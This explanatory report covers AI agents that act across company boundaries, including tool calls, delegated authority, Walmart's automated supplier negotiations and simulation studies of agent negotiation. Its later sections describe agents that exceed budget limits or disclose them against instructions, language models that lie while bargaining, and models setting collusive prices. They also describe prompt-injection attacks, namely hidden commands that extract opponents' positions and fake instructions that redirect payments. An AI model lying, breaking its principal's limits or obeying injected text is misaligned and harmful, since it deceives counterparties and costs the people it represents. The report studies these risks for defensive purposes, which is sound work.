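# Delegating organisational decisions to AI agents that act across company boundaries

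## How an AI agent plans and acts, and what an organisation delegates to it

An AI agent is a language model inside software that lets it plan, act through tools, observe the result and repeat until it has finished a task. Organisations first used language models mostly to draft and summarise text, and an employee decided what to do with it. An agent can send a reply, change a record or place an order itself. To do so, it often calls software that belongs to another company, such as a supplier's ordering system or a payment service.

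Delegation means giving an agent that kind of work. The agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. The deploying organisation is the one that puts the agent to work, whether or not it built the agent. In a business, the principal and the deploying organisation are usually the same. The stakes depend on how many of the agent's choices are consequential decisions, meaning decisions that commit money, change someone's rights or access to a service, or destroy something that is hard to restore.

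### The loop

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when it runs in a loop, in which it plans how to make progress, acts with the tools available, observes the outcome and starts again. This description of the loop comes from *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report by the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, for the Australian government. The report does not count a system without the loop as an agent.

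Developers call the software around the model the harness. It runs the loop, carries out the actions that the model's text describes, turns the outcomes back into text, and may hold some actions until a person approves them. (Reid and colleagues keep a second word, scaffold, for the part that supplies tools and memory. In everyday use "harness" tends to cover both.)

An office manager might tell an agent to keep the kitchen stocked with coffee. The model's first output might be a request to look up the stock. The harness queries the inventory and returns "four bags". The next output is a request for the supplier's price list, and the process continues until the supplier confirms an order. If the supplier has run out, the agent can try another roast, even though no programmer wrote code for that case. This flexibility is the reason to use an agent, but it also means nobody can list in advance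 everything the agent might do.

Reid and colleagues use words like "plan" and "decide" as a convenience, for outputs that people would associate with planning if a person had produced them. They make no claim about understanding or intent.

### One tool call, from the model's text to another company's server

The division of labour in Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the company's developer documentation, is strict. The model writes a structured request, some other program carries it out, and the outcome returns as more text for the model to process. That request is a tool call. For the coffee order it goes roughly like this:

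1. The harness sends the model the conversation so far and a list of tools. Each tool has a name, a description and a schema, which fixes what arguments it takes. One might be `place_order`, with an item, a quantity and a delivery date.
2. The model returns the name of the tool and values for its arguments: coffee, 18, 03-07-2026. Nothing outside the model has changed yet. The harness could throw the text away at no cost.
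3. The harness reads the call. It can pass the call on at once, refuse it, or show it to an employee and wait.
4. The harness turns the call into a request to the supplier's API, the interface through which one program asks another to do something. It attaches an access token, a string that proves to the supplier's server that the caller may act for the office's account.
5. The supplier's server checks the token, books the order and returns a confirmation.
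6. The harness adds the confirmation to the conversation and sends everything back to the model, which produces either another call or a closing message.

Approval belongs at step 3, because by the end of step 5 the order exists in somebody else's books.

Many such requests now follow the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools. An example request from the Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that looks after the standard, contains a tool's name, its arguments and a few technical details about the calling program, but no reason for the call. If the tool accesses a customer's account, an access token is sent too. The Model Context Protocol (2025), in a revision since superseded, already required the calling program to send the token with every request, even within a single session, and OpenAI expects the receiving server to verify it each time. Verification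 establishes whether the token permits the operation on that account, but not whether the person the agent is acting for wanted that item or quantity.

The rules on approval are less strict than the rules on tokens. The Model Context Protocol (2026) states that a person "should" always be able to deny a tool call, and in technical standards "should" allows exceptions where "must" does not. By default, OpenAI asks the developer to approve each call before any data goes to another company's server. A developer who trusts the server can exempt particular tools, or set the approval requirement to "never" for the whole server, so that calls reach the supplier without a person approving them. OpenAI gives speed as the reason for doing this.

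Developers can also choose how much of a call to leave to the model, though this option gets less attention. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, advises against having the model fill in arguments that the application already knows. A refund tool, for instance, can take the order number from the program's own records, so the model cannot refund the wrong order by mistyping its number. Similarly, the office could set the supplier and a maximum quantity in ordinary code and leave only the date to the model.

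Part of the loop may run on the model vendor's computers instead of the customer's. Anthropic runs web search and a few other tools on its own servers, and usually reports each call to the customer's application afterwards. When a developer connects an OpenAI model to an outside server, OpenAI's service contacts that server. An order for coffee can therefore pass through three companies: the office, the model's vendor and the supplier.

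### Recommending, executing and being able to

Whether a message an agent writes is advice or an action depends on whether the agent may send it itself. *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier* (Holmström, 2026) describes three tiers of delegation at a billing-support desk. At the lowest tier, the agent looks up the invoice and drafts a reply, and an employee sends it. At the middle tier, the agent sends standard invoice-status messages itself if the ledger entry matches, the company has approved the wording, and nothing such as a hardship claim or a fraud signal calls for a person. At the highest tier, it closes a narrow class of routine cases without asking first, but it still may not waive a charge.

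Holmström worries that desks climb this ladder without anyone deciding that they should. Somebody adds a one-click send button, or gives the system write access to case fields because copying and pasting is tedious, and the system now executes what it used to recommend. He wants companies to authorise each move up separately, with its own evidence. He argues from a constructed example and doesn't count the companies where this has happened, but it takes only an ordinary software change, so it is probably not rare.

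His example also distinguishes delegated authority, which is what the principal has permitted the agent to decide or do, from technical ability, which is what the agent's tools and tokens let it do. People easily confuse the two. The instruction "Never waive a fee without approval" limits the agent's authority, while write access to customer accounts is a technical ability. If that access includes the fee field, only the wording of that instruction keeps the agent from waiving fees without approval.

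Real products have gaps of this kind. Every access token has a scope, the set of operations and resources that it permits. OpenAI's older built-in connectors, which its existing models still support, include Gmail tools that only search and read mail but need a token with a scope called `gmail.modify`. The matching Outlook tools need only `Mail.Read`. The Gmail token therefore permits more than the agent can do through the connector, and whoever holds a token can usually use it. Narrower scopes and signed mandates (checkable records of what a principal has authorised) are technical attempts to close the gap.

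In *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026) propose that teams write down an agent's authority before building it. Their main example is a hospital agent that prepares patients for discharge. The agent may read the chart and compare medication lists on its own. It may draft discharge instructions but must leave them for a clinician. It may never sign the discharge order, change a standing prescription or send the instructions to the patient, even though sending them is technically trivial. The paper also recommends explicit conditions for giving up, such as chart data that stays missing for two hours, because an agent without them will keep trying whether or not anyone has decided that it should. Teams would first ask whether the job needs an agent at all. The paper's second example, a tool that comments on code changes, does not need one because its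 steps are predictable enough for a simple prompted model.

In *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026) distinguish authority, which determines which decisions an agent may make, from autonomy, which measures how independently it makes them in practice. An agent can have authority over large orders and still consult a buyer on each one. They scored the autonomy of agents in a simulated beer distribution game, in which each tier of a supply chain orders from the tier above. Autonomy was only weakly linked to costs. More autonomy helped the tiers nearer the factory and hurt those nearer the customer. One simulated game is limited evidence about real supply chains, but the result does count against assuming that more autonomy makes a system better.

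### What the economics of delegation adds

Economists studied delegation long before software could act. Their "agents" were people, such as managers working for shareholders or employees working for an employer. Michael Jensen and William Meckling gave the standard account in 1976. A principal delegates to save time or to use someone else's skill, but the agent's aims differ somewhat from the principal's. The principal therefore pays for monitoring, and the agent may pay for guarantees of good conduct. Some loss still remains, because perfect supervision would cost more than it saved.

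Much of this applies to AI agents, but incentives are a large exception. Human agents depart from instructions partly out of self-interest, which pay, dismissal and legal liability help restrain. Reid and colleagues point out that dismissal and liability do not deter software. They attribute an AI agent's departures instead to the gap between what a principal meant by an instruction and how the agent interprets it at runtime, and they add that an agent does not know an organisation's standards of conduct unless someone supplies them. A company cannot motivate an AI agent with pay, but it can monitor the agent, limit what it does and give it better instructions.

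In 1997, Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions and goes to whoever has the information. The distinction applies well to approval buttons. A boss who knows nothing about a proposal will tend to accept it, and the more proposals arrive, the less the boss can know about each. If an employee must approve 200 of an agent's tool calls a day and has time to look into 20, she has formal authority over all 200, but the agent has real authority over the 180 she doesn't check.

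Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies both theories to AI and finds that a system which draws up the options and frames the trade-offs shapes the result even where a manager signs off on everything. Park, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, adds that a company which buys its model from a vendor practises "stacked delegation", because it delegates to a system whose limits the vendor has set. The company can adjust prompts and workflows but not the underlying training. To test this, he compared a Llama model, whose weights Meta publishes, before and after alignment training, in which a vendor tunes a model towards values the vendor has chosen. After the training, the model was substantially less able to change its recommendation when the business context gave a legitimate reason to. Leading commercial models were about as rigid or more so. His scenarios concern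 advice, not action, and some of that rigidity presumably keeps a model from recommending something dangerous. But agents run on these same models, so an organisation that deploys them also takes on the vendor's choices.

### How small error rates add up

An agent that rarely makes a mistake at any one step can still fail often on long tasks. Suppose each step succeeds 99% of the time, errors are independent, and a single error spoils the task. The chance that all n steps succeed is then 0.99ⁿ, which is about 82% for 20 steps and 61% for 50. To complete 50 steps without error 95% of the time, the agent would need an error rate of roughly one in a thousand per step.

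The assumption of independence is doubtful. Reid and colleagues report Barrak's study of a pipeline in which one model planned, another executed and a third criticised. A flawed initial plan was the largest single predictor of failure, and the later stages corrected only a small fraction of earlier mistakes. This makes failed runs worse, since every later step builds on the mistake, but it does not change the 82%, because a run with a bad first step has already failed.

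The more important assumption is that nobody checks the work until the end. Suppose a check after each step catches nine errors in ten, and the harness then redoes the step correctly. The error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance of completing 50 steps rises from 61% to about 95%. Programming comes close to this because tests run automatically and reveal mistakes quickly, which Reid and colleagues give as a reason why agents do so well at it. But in law, a qualified practitioner has to verify the work, so checking every step is expensive.

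Two things can make results worse than the more optimistic figure suggests. The first is a checker that tends to make the same mistakes as the agent. Kim and colleagues evaluated more than 350 language models and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, so a second model catches fewer errors than it would if the models erred independently.

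Recovery also requires an earlier state to return to. A company can restore its own records from a saved copy, but doing so does not undo an order that a supplier has accepted. A check before `place_order` can catch an error while the company can still correct it, whereas a check afterwards may only reveal the problem. A company with a limited budget for checking should probably use most of it just before the steps that another company will act on.

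### Three settings for governing agents

How much an organisation can check and undo depends on who governs the other systems involved. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three settings by the least governance that any two interacting agents share.

Under *singular governance*, one organisation governs every agent. For example, a company's IT help desk might use one agent to sort tickets and another to reset passwords. The company can log what both agents do, change their permissions and stop either one, and it trusts them because it knows where they came from.

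In *federated governance*, several organisations deploy agents under shared rules. They may have negotiated the rules themselves, or a marketplace operator may have set them as a condition of entry. The report compares this to aviation, where a flight from Sydney to Singapore involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, and is routine because both sides work within a common international framework.

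*Open environments* have no common authority. An agent on the public internet may not be able to determine whom another party represents, or whether that party is an agent at all. Reid and colleagues advise treating every counterparty in these environments as possibly hostile. An organisation must then either restrict its agent severely or rely on voluntary standards for identity and reputation, which are still immature.

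A company chooses its setting when it decides where to operate, but the setting can also change without the company noticing. For example, if a company builds a service agent for human customers and a customer sends an agent instead, the system it thought it governed alone now includes an agent it does not govern.

However, the scheme classifies relations between agents, so it does not count an agent calling another company's ordinary software as crossing a boundary. Reid and colleagues also treat a company and the vendor that runs its model as jointly deploying a single agent, where Park would see an outside party with control over the limits. For working out who can stop or reverse an action, it is more useful to define an organisational boundary as the point past which one organisation can no longer by itself see, control or reverse what happens. By that definition, the coffee order crosses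 a boundary when it reaches the supplier's server, whether an agent or a database receives it.

### What changes at a boundary

The first change is that each company can see only its own side of the interaction. It can log what its own agent did, but it has no access to the other company's logs, identity systems or monitoring, and doesn't know how the other agent works. When something goes wrong, each company has only part of the records, and neither can trace the problem beyond its own systems unless they have agreed on a way to combine them.

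A company also cannot reverse an agent's action alone when another company is involved. Once a supplier has accepted an order, it may ship goods, set stock aside or commit subcontractors. The buyer can ask the supplier to cancel, invoke a cancellation clause or go to court, all of which happen at human speed. The Gradient report illustrates this with an invented purchase of server hardware. A company authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000, realises midway through several days of negotiation that it meant $10,000, and lowers the limit. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new one. Within one company this would be a bug to fix, but because the deal involves another company, it goes to the marketplace's dispute process.

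Two organisations can also use the same term, or the same field in the same form, and mean different things by it. The report's example is a coffee order that passes between a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent as a record with three fields.

| Field | Value in the record | Buyer's reading | Supplier's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| order_item | coffee | coffee | coffee |
| quantity | 18 | 18 bags | 18 crates |
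| delivery_date | 03-07-2026 | 7 March | 3 July |

The buyer writes dates with the month first and counts in bags, while the supplier writes the day first and counts in crates. The coffee will therefore arrive 118 days later than the buyer expects, and if a crate holds twelve bags, the buyer will receive 216 bags instead of 18.

Neither agent made an error by its own organisation's conventions, and each company's log would show that its agent handled the order correctly. The record is complete, every field has a value of the right type, and it would pass an automatic format check. The agents misunderstood each other even though they were already following the usual advice for preventing this, which is to replace free text with structured records.

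Both sides can easily prevent this mistake in advance by agreeing on a date format that puts the year first, adding a field for the unit, and defining what "delivery" means. Reid and colleagues also suggest that both agents restate the terms before either commits. A restatement such as "Eighteen crates, to arrive on 3 July" would expose the mistake before anyone acted on the order. If the supplier's agent only replies "18, 03-07-2026", the two agents will appear to agree and neither will notice the mistake.

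### What organisations had deployed by 2026

Most deployments in 2026 were more modest than these scenarios. Reid and colleagues consulted people at online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups that sell agents, and describe two main patterns as of mid-year. Inside organisations, agents wrote code, did research and helped with scheduling, mostly where a person or an automatic test could check the output. Agents that dealt with outsiders had much narrower jobs. They turned submitted documents into structured data, or answered customers' questions from a handbook of standard procedures. Even most of the start-ups Reid and colleagues knew of sold tightly limited agents.

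Organisations rarely connected agents to one another deliberately. Coding tools were the main exception, since a lead agent often hands parts of a job to several worker agents. Elsewhere, one agent might pass a customer's query to another, but usually only one was active at a time. Some agents also interacted by accident, through a calendar or document that several of them could edit.

These findings come from conversations, not a survey. The report names ten people consulted on industry practice and describes its results as a snapshot of a fast-moving field. Its explanation for the caution is still persuasive. A conventional risk assessment starts from a list of what a system will do, and nobody can write that list for a flexible agent. Assessors then refuse to approve the project, which either stalls or is narrowed until someone can write the list. Outsiders also have little information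 for judging an agent's safety. Arora and colleagues cite a 2025 index of 30 deployed agents in which the developers of 25 had disclosed no internal safety evaluations, though they may have run tests they did not publish.

Consumers, by contrast, can run agents without anyone else's approval. Reid and colleagues describe people doing this with broad, goal-driven agents such as the open-source OpenClaw, and these agents have begun to appear as customers of business services. Connecting an agent to outside companies has also become easier since the report came out. For models released after 1 September 2026, OpenAI has replaced its built-in connectors with direct links to servers, including those that other companies run. This change is evidence of what developers can build, but it is little evidence of how many organisations let an agent make commitments on their behalf.

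An agent with a single task can still do harm, because it can spend money. A few such agents were already spending money in dealings with other companies. The Gradient report mentions HappyRobot, whose agents negotiate rates with carriers and book loads by phone and email for freight operators including DHL and Ryder. The carriers' negotiators were still mostly people.

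## Walmart's supplier negotiations, and experiments with agents on both sides

Walmart began using software to negotiate with its suppliers in January 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT came out. The software came from Pactum, a start-up. Fortune (2021) reported that its co-founder Martin Rand was inspired by a negotiation course at Harvard. Only Walmart's side was automated, and a person still negotiated for each supplier. Researchers have since tested negotiations with agents on both sides, mostly in simulations, and found that they can lose money in ways that Walmart's design largely prevented.

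### What Walmart delegated

Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers. About a fifth of them had signed standard terms, often without any negotiation, because hiring more buyers to negotiate with them would have cost more than it saved. Purchasing departments call these "tail-end" suppliers. Harvard Business Review's *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (2022) gives the fullest account of how Walmart automated negotiations with them. Michael DeWitt, who co-wrote it, ran the project at Walmart.

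The pilot ran for three months at Walmart Canada. It covered only goods and services that Walmart uses but does not sell, such as carts and fleet services, which kept the risk to its shops low. Five buyers took part, along with staff from finance, treasury and legal. The buyers picked pre-approved suppliers for which Walmart had accurate payment data and saw room for better terms.

Walmart wanted either a discount for paying early or more time to pay without a discount. In return, it could give up its right to end a contract immediately without cause and instead promise 30, 60 or 90 days' written notice. It could also offer some suppliers a chance to sell it more in exchange for lower prices. People had to work out these trades in advance and give the software exact terms, such as what Walmart would concede for moving from payment after 10 days to payment after 15, 20, 30, 45 or 60. The legal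 department checked both the script and the resulting contract against company policy.

The software therefore had narrow authority to choose among trades that employees had already priced. Approval took place before the negotiation instead of at the end, and the buyer took no part once the software was running.

Harvard Business Review does not report what happened to suppliers that reached no agreement. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation* describes the early negotiations as renegotiations of existing contracts, so the old terms presumably stayed in force. Pactum's current product sends anything outside the customer's limits to the customer's staff, according to its marketing page *Capture savings*. It also lets the customer use one click to reapproach suppliers that declined.

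### The results, and who reported them

Walmart invited about 100 suppliers, and 89 took part. The software reached agreement with 64% of them, or about 57. Walmart had estimated that the project would pay for itself if 20% agreed. Negotiations took 11 days on average because suppliers could reply when it suited them. Walmart saved an average of 1.5% on the spending it negotiated and extended its payment period to an average of 35 days. After it improved the scripts and added suppliers in the United States, Chile and South Africa, the agreement rate rose to 68% and the average saving to 3%.

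Most suppliers seem to have liked the chatbot, though the interviews after the pilot covered only those that had reached a deal. Harvard Business Review reports that 83% found the system easy to use and liked being able to make counteroffers. MIT Sloan Management Review, citing the same article, gives 67% for ease of use and 83% for the counteroffers. Some suppliers would have preferred to meet a person, and others disliked the wordy script, which did not let them go back a step. Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* later cited a figure of roughly 75% who preferred the chatbot to a human negotiator.

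Later figures are larger and harder to interpret. MIT Sloan Management Review puts Walmart's average savings from the chatbot at 7% to 10% and says mid-sized suppliers now use it too. The same article reports more than $7 billion of spending, but that figure covers all of Walmart International's automated negotiations, including online auctions in which suppliers underbid one another. By 2026, Pactum claimed to have more than 50 large customers with combined spending of $55 billion. In July, Procurement Magazine (2026) described Walmart as using Pactum at scale for payment terms and price discounts, which is good evidence that the programme survived but only weak evidence of its current savings. According to MIT Center for Transportation & Logistics' *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, Walmart also lets AI settle replenishment terms for cheap, frequently bought goods without human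 approval. It may use other software for this.

Almost all of this evidence comes from Walmart, Pactum or people who worked with them. Mary Lacity and Remko van Hoek wrote both the MIT Sloan article and, with DeWitt, the Harvard one. The pilot had no reported comparison group, and buyers had chosen suppliers with room for improvement, so the 1.5% savings should not be expected from a typical supplier. The agreement rate is more credible than the savings because measuring it only requires counting contracts. A teaching case from the Thunderbird School of Global Management is a little more critical and mentions difficulties in maintaining supplier relationships at Walmart or at Maersk, a shipping company that ran a similar pilot.

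### How far the early system was scripted

Buyers wrote scenarios, and Pactum turned them into structured scripts that led the supplier from one question to the next. Machine learning played some part, but Lacity and van Hoek stress that such tools "produce deterministic outcomes", meaning the company knows beforehand what the software can agree to. The 2021 system was probably not an AI agent, if an agent is defined as a language model running in a loop.

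That may have changed, as *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) describes Walmart as using Pactum's language-model agents with thousands of suppliers. It is unclear how much those models decide, since a model could word the messages while ordinary code still picks the offers. This matters a great deal for risk, because a supplier cannot argue its way to more than a fixed table of trades contains, whereas a language model that sets its own offers has no such limit unless someone builds one.

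### A bargaining range in numbers

Suppose an office wants a year of cleaning. It will pay at most $10,000, because another firm has quoted that price. The cleaning company needs at least $8,000 to cover its costs. Any price in between leaves both sides better off than no deal, and the $2,000 difference is the surplus they are bargaining over. If *b* is the buyer's maximum, *s* the seller's minimum and *p* the price, the buyer's share of the surplus is (*b* − *p*)/(*b* − *s*), so at $9,000 each side gets half.

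Now suppose the office's agent tells the seller's agent that it can pay up to $10,000. The seller's agent can ask for $9,900, because the office would still prefer that to no deal, and it has little reason to ask for less. Or suppose the seller opens at $9,600, expecting to come down, and the office's agent accepts because $9,600 is within budget.

| What the buyer's agent does | Price | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain |
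|---|---|---|---|
| Bargains to the midpoint | $9,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Accepts the first offer | $9,600 | $400 | $1,600 |
| Reveals its limit | $9,900 | $100 | $1,900 |
| Exceeds its limit | $10,300 | −$300 | $2,300 |

A spending check would catch only the last of these. Accepting the first offer would trigger no alert, but it costs the office $600 more than settling at the midpoint, or $300,000 over 500 similar contracts.

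### Agents that take the first offer

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) studies whole markets of agents using a simulation built at Microsoft. Assistant agents shop for customers, and service agents represent restaurants or contractors. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented, and the researchers ran each experiment five times. They tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as well as smaller open ones. A customer's agent searches, asks businesses about prices and amenities, receives proposals and pays for one. The customer gains the value of the order minus its price, but the value counts only if the business meets every requirement, so an agent that buys the right meal at a restaurant without the requested parking loses the customer money.

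When the researchers gave the agents the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total outcome. But every model strongly favoured the first proposal to arrive, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time and rarely choosing the third. The least biased result came from GPT-4.1 with contractors, where it chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time. Bansal and colleagues conclude that answering first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage, so a business in such a market might gain more by responding faster than by lowering its prices.

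When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned. The researchers suspect that the two problems compound, because a longer list contains more poor matches, and one of those may well be the first to reply.

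These models date from 2025, but newer ones still show first-offer bias. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (July 2026) reports that frontier models acting as sellers "fixate on immediate bids" when they could look for another buyer. It proposes extra training as the remedy. A deploying organisation could also, without a new model, have the harness block any acceptance until three quotes have arrived or a deadline has passed. All the evidence for first-offer bias comes from simulations. The bias had little opportunity to appear in Walmart's early software, because each conversation concerned one supplier's terms and a person had already decided which trades were acceptable.

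### Limits that agents broke or gave away

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models negotiate over 50 real products, including cars, electronics and homes. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. Both agents knew the retail price. The buyer's agent also knew its budget, the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, and each had instructions to refuse any deal beyond that limit. Buyers went over budget in 0.36% of cases with GPT-4o-mini, the lowest rate, and in 11.76% with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model with the highest. OpenAI's o3, the strongest negotiator overall, went over budget in 2.73%. No buyer overspent when its budget was at or above the retail price.

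When the buyer's budget was 20% above the retail price, several of the older models paid more than retail. Typically the seller's agent asked about the budget early on, the buyer's agent disclosed it despite being told not to unless necessary, and the seller's agent then based its price on that figure. Agents also bargained less hard when they had more to spend, and the average discount was almost nine percentage points smaller at the top of the budget range than at the bottom. An organisation can avoid much of this by keeping the true maximum out of the model's instructions, giving the model a lower target and enforcing the maximum in ordinary code.

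A newer study is more reassuring about strong models. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Only the buyer knows whether demand is high or low, and the two sides have ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment. Each unit costs $30 to make and sells for $60. An order of 40 units therefore costs the seller $1,200 and can bring the buyer at most $2,400, so one side is certain to lose money if the payment falls outside that range.

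In the main experiment, each model bargained with a copy of itself, 2,160 times in all. With the oldest or weakest model from each company, 19.2% of negotiations ended in a contract with an expected loss for one side, although the models had been instructed to refuse such contracts. The rate was 36.2% for GPT-4o-mini alone, 0.6% for mid-range models and zero for flagships. When flagships from different companies met, three of 1,440 negotiations ended in such a contract, each time with Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as the seller.

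Breaking a limit is thus mainly a failure of weaker models, but a company with thousands of small contracts has a reason to pick a cheap model. Liang and Xu recommend an automatic profit check for weaker models. The check is a line or two of arithmetic that the harness can run before it sends an acceptance, so there is little reason to leave it out for stronger models either.

### Worse terms for the weaker agent

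Strong agents also get better prices from weak ones within the permitted range. In the 2025 haggling experiment, Zhu and colleagues compared 39 deals that all the pairings had completed. When the seller used DeepSeek-R1, buyers with a weak model paid 1% to 2% more than a buyer using DeepSeek-R1. Sellers with a weak model fared worse, receiving 7% to 14% less.

Liang and Xu found the same pattern within one company's models. The smaller GPT-5-mini got 35.2% of the surplus when it bought from GPT-5.2, and GPT-5.2 got 52.3% when it bought from GPT-5-mini. Between companies, though, a model's general ability was a poor guide to its share. Qwen3-Max, a flagship model, kept only 27.3% of the surplus when it sold to the other two, while Gemini 3 Pro took 66.7% as a buyer. A purchasing department can't predict its agent's results from a general benchmark and would have to test the agent against the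 kinds of agent it expects to meet.

The split also depends on how the principal tells the agent to value time. Each side in these negotiations had a stated discount factor. With a factor of 0.9, a dollar agreed one round later counts as 90 cents. Patient buyers facing impatient sellers got 70.9% of the surplus, while impatient buyers facing patient sellers got 40.2%. Since a round between two agents takes seconds, a company can choose a discount factor unrelated to what delay costs it. Liang and Xu attribute 90% of the explained variation in the split to patience, but all the factors they varied together explain only about 15% of the total variation, so the split in any single deal remains hard to predict.

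Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used a market for real goods to test the effect of having a weaker agent. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees each received a budget of $100 and told Claude in a short interview what they would sell, what they might buy and how they wanted it to bargain. Their agents then posted listings and haggled in Slack, the company's chat system, without asking anyone for approval. The researchers ran four copies of the market. In two of them everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's best model, and in the other two each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. People carried out the deals from only one of the all-Opus markets, where agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. They brought in their things afterwards and exchanged them.

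Across the four markets, where the median price was $12, an Opus agent got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling the same item and paid $2.45 less when buying. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. People did not notice the difference, rating Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 participants who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce.

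Project Deal lies between simulation and deployment. One agent bought a real snowboard, identical to one its owner already had, but the participants were volunteers dealing with colleagues for small sums. Its finding that telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on prices may not generalise. In a competition described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), 253 entrants wrote instructions for the same model, GPT-4o-mini, and the instructions made a large difference to the results of about 120,000 negotiations. Friendly agents reached more deals, but domineering ones got more from each deal. The entrants had days to test and refine their prompts, whereas Anthropic's employees spent less than ten minutes in their interviews, which may be enough to explain why the two studies' results differ.

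### The case for negotiating small contracts

The main argument for delegation, made in an interview about Pactum in Procurement Magazine (2026), is that most suppliers would otherwise not be negotiated with at all. Genuine Cable Group, an American company that was preparing its own chatbot in 2023, has tens of thousands of suppliers, some with contracts of only $10,000 a year. A 3% saving on such a contract is $300, and if a buyer's time costs $75 an hour, four hours of work would cancel it out. Software that can hold 2,000 negotiations at once avoids this problem, and Genuine Cable's vendor takes its fee out of the savings.

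The laboratory failures also matter less here, because the experiments compare agents with an ideal negotiator, while a tail-end supplier's real alternative is a standard contract. If the office in the earlier example already pays $9,800 for cleaning, an agent that accepts the first offer of $9,600 still saves it $200. A mediocre negotiator is worth having as long as it cannot agree to anything worse than the existing terms, which Walmart's limits roughly ensured. An agent that negotiates new contracts in free text has no existing terms to use as a limit, so someone has to set the worst acceptable terms in code.

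Part of Walmart's saving, however, is a transfer from its suppliers. If a supplier that borrows at 8% a year is paid after 35 days instead of 10, the delay costs it about 0.5% of every invoice. The longer notice period may well be worth more to the supplier than that, but the published accounts include figures only for Walmart's gain, and the evidence for the suppliers' gain comes from satisfaction surveys.

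### Deception

Language models bluff when they negotiate. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) used exercises from a business school's negotiation course to run over 25,000 negotiations between agents, plus 167 sessions with trained students. In a property sale, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the surplus against the students. In a job negotiation with several issues, neither side had a clear advantage. Other language models judged how often each agent had lied, and people checked a sample of the verdicts. The rate of lying was about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro, 34% for GPT-5.2, 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 11% for Grok 4. It tended to be higher when price was the only issue, probably because the other side cannot check a claim about costs or a rival quote. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was 23% with several issues and 50% with price alone.

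Agents that lied more than their opponents got slightly more of the surplus, about two percentage points more when the difference in lying was one standard deviation. Grok 4 negotiated competitively while lying far less than most, so an organisation does not have to accept a dishonest agent to get a capable one.

An agent can also attack another agent through prompt injection, which means placing text that the other agent will read and treat as an instruction. In Vaccaro and colleagues' competition, the entry that claimed the most value used hidden commands to make opponents reveal their positions, then pressed them with a stock question from Chris Voss, a former FBI negotiator. Its counterparts rated it among the worst 4% to deal with. Its author reported working for a company that sells AI negotiation to large corporations. In Magentic Marketplace, fake instructions in a restaurant's description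 often made agents running GPT-4o or the small open models send every payment to that restaurant, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune.

All of this evidence comes from experiments. None of the accounts of Walmart's system describes deceptive bargaining, and a script that lawyers have read gives an agent little opportunity to deceive. An agent that improvises has more opportunity, and its deception may later harm the company it represents, because a false statement about a material fact can allow the other side to cancel the contract.

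### Tacit price coordination

Sellers coordinate tacitly when each keeps its price high because it expects the others to do the same, without any agreement between them. In 2024, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer showed that language models can do this on their own. They had models set prices for competing firms in a simulated market, told them to seek long-run profit, and did not mention collusion. Prices settled above the competitive level, and small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how far above it they settled.

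Some evidence comes from real markets, but it concerns older pricing software. Stephanie Assad and three other economists studied German petrol stations and inferred from price patterns which ones had adopted algorithmic pricing. Where only two stations competed, margins rose if both had adopted it, but not if only one had. It is unknown whether deployed negotiating agents do anything similar. Private negotiation makes it harder, because a supplier cannot see what its rivals agreed to. A shared vendor could make it easier if its software used what it learned from one customer's negotiations when negotiating for that customer's competitors. No public evidence suggests that Pactum does this, but a customer would be sensible to rule it out in the contract.

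### Who is bound by a bad deal

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, provides that two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. An office whose agent agrees to pay $9,900 for cleaning therefore cannot get out of the contract merely by showing that no employee saw the offer. Anthropic writes that legal frameworks for models that transact on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet", which is too strong on the question of whether a contract exists.

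Deals that no sensible person would have approved are harder to judge. Singapore's Court of Appeal decided such a case in 2020, *Quoine v B2C2*. After a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange, trading programs had made deals at about 250 times the market rate, and the exchange reversed them. The court held that the exchange had no right to reverse the deals. To judge whether anyone had knowingly exploited a mistake, the court looked at what the programmer knew, because the program could only do what its programmer had written. That reasoning fits Pactum's early scripts well but fits a language model badly, since nobody wrote the model's offer in advance.

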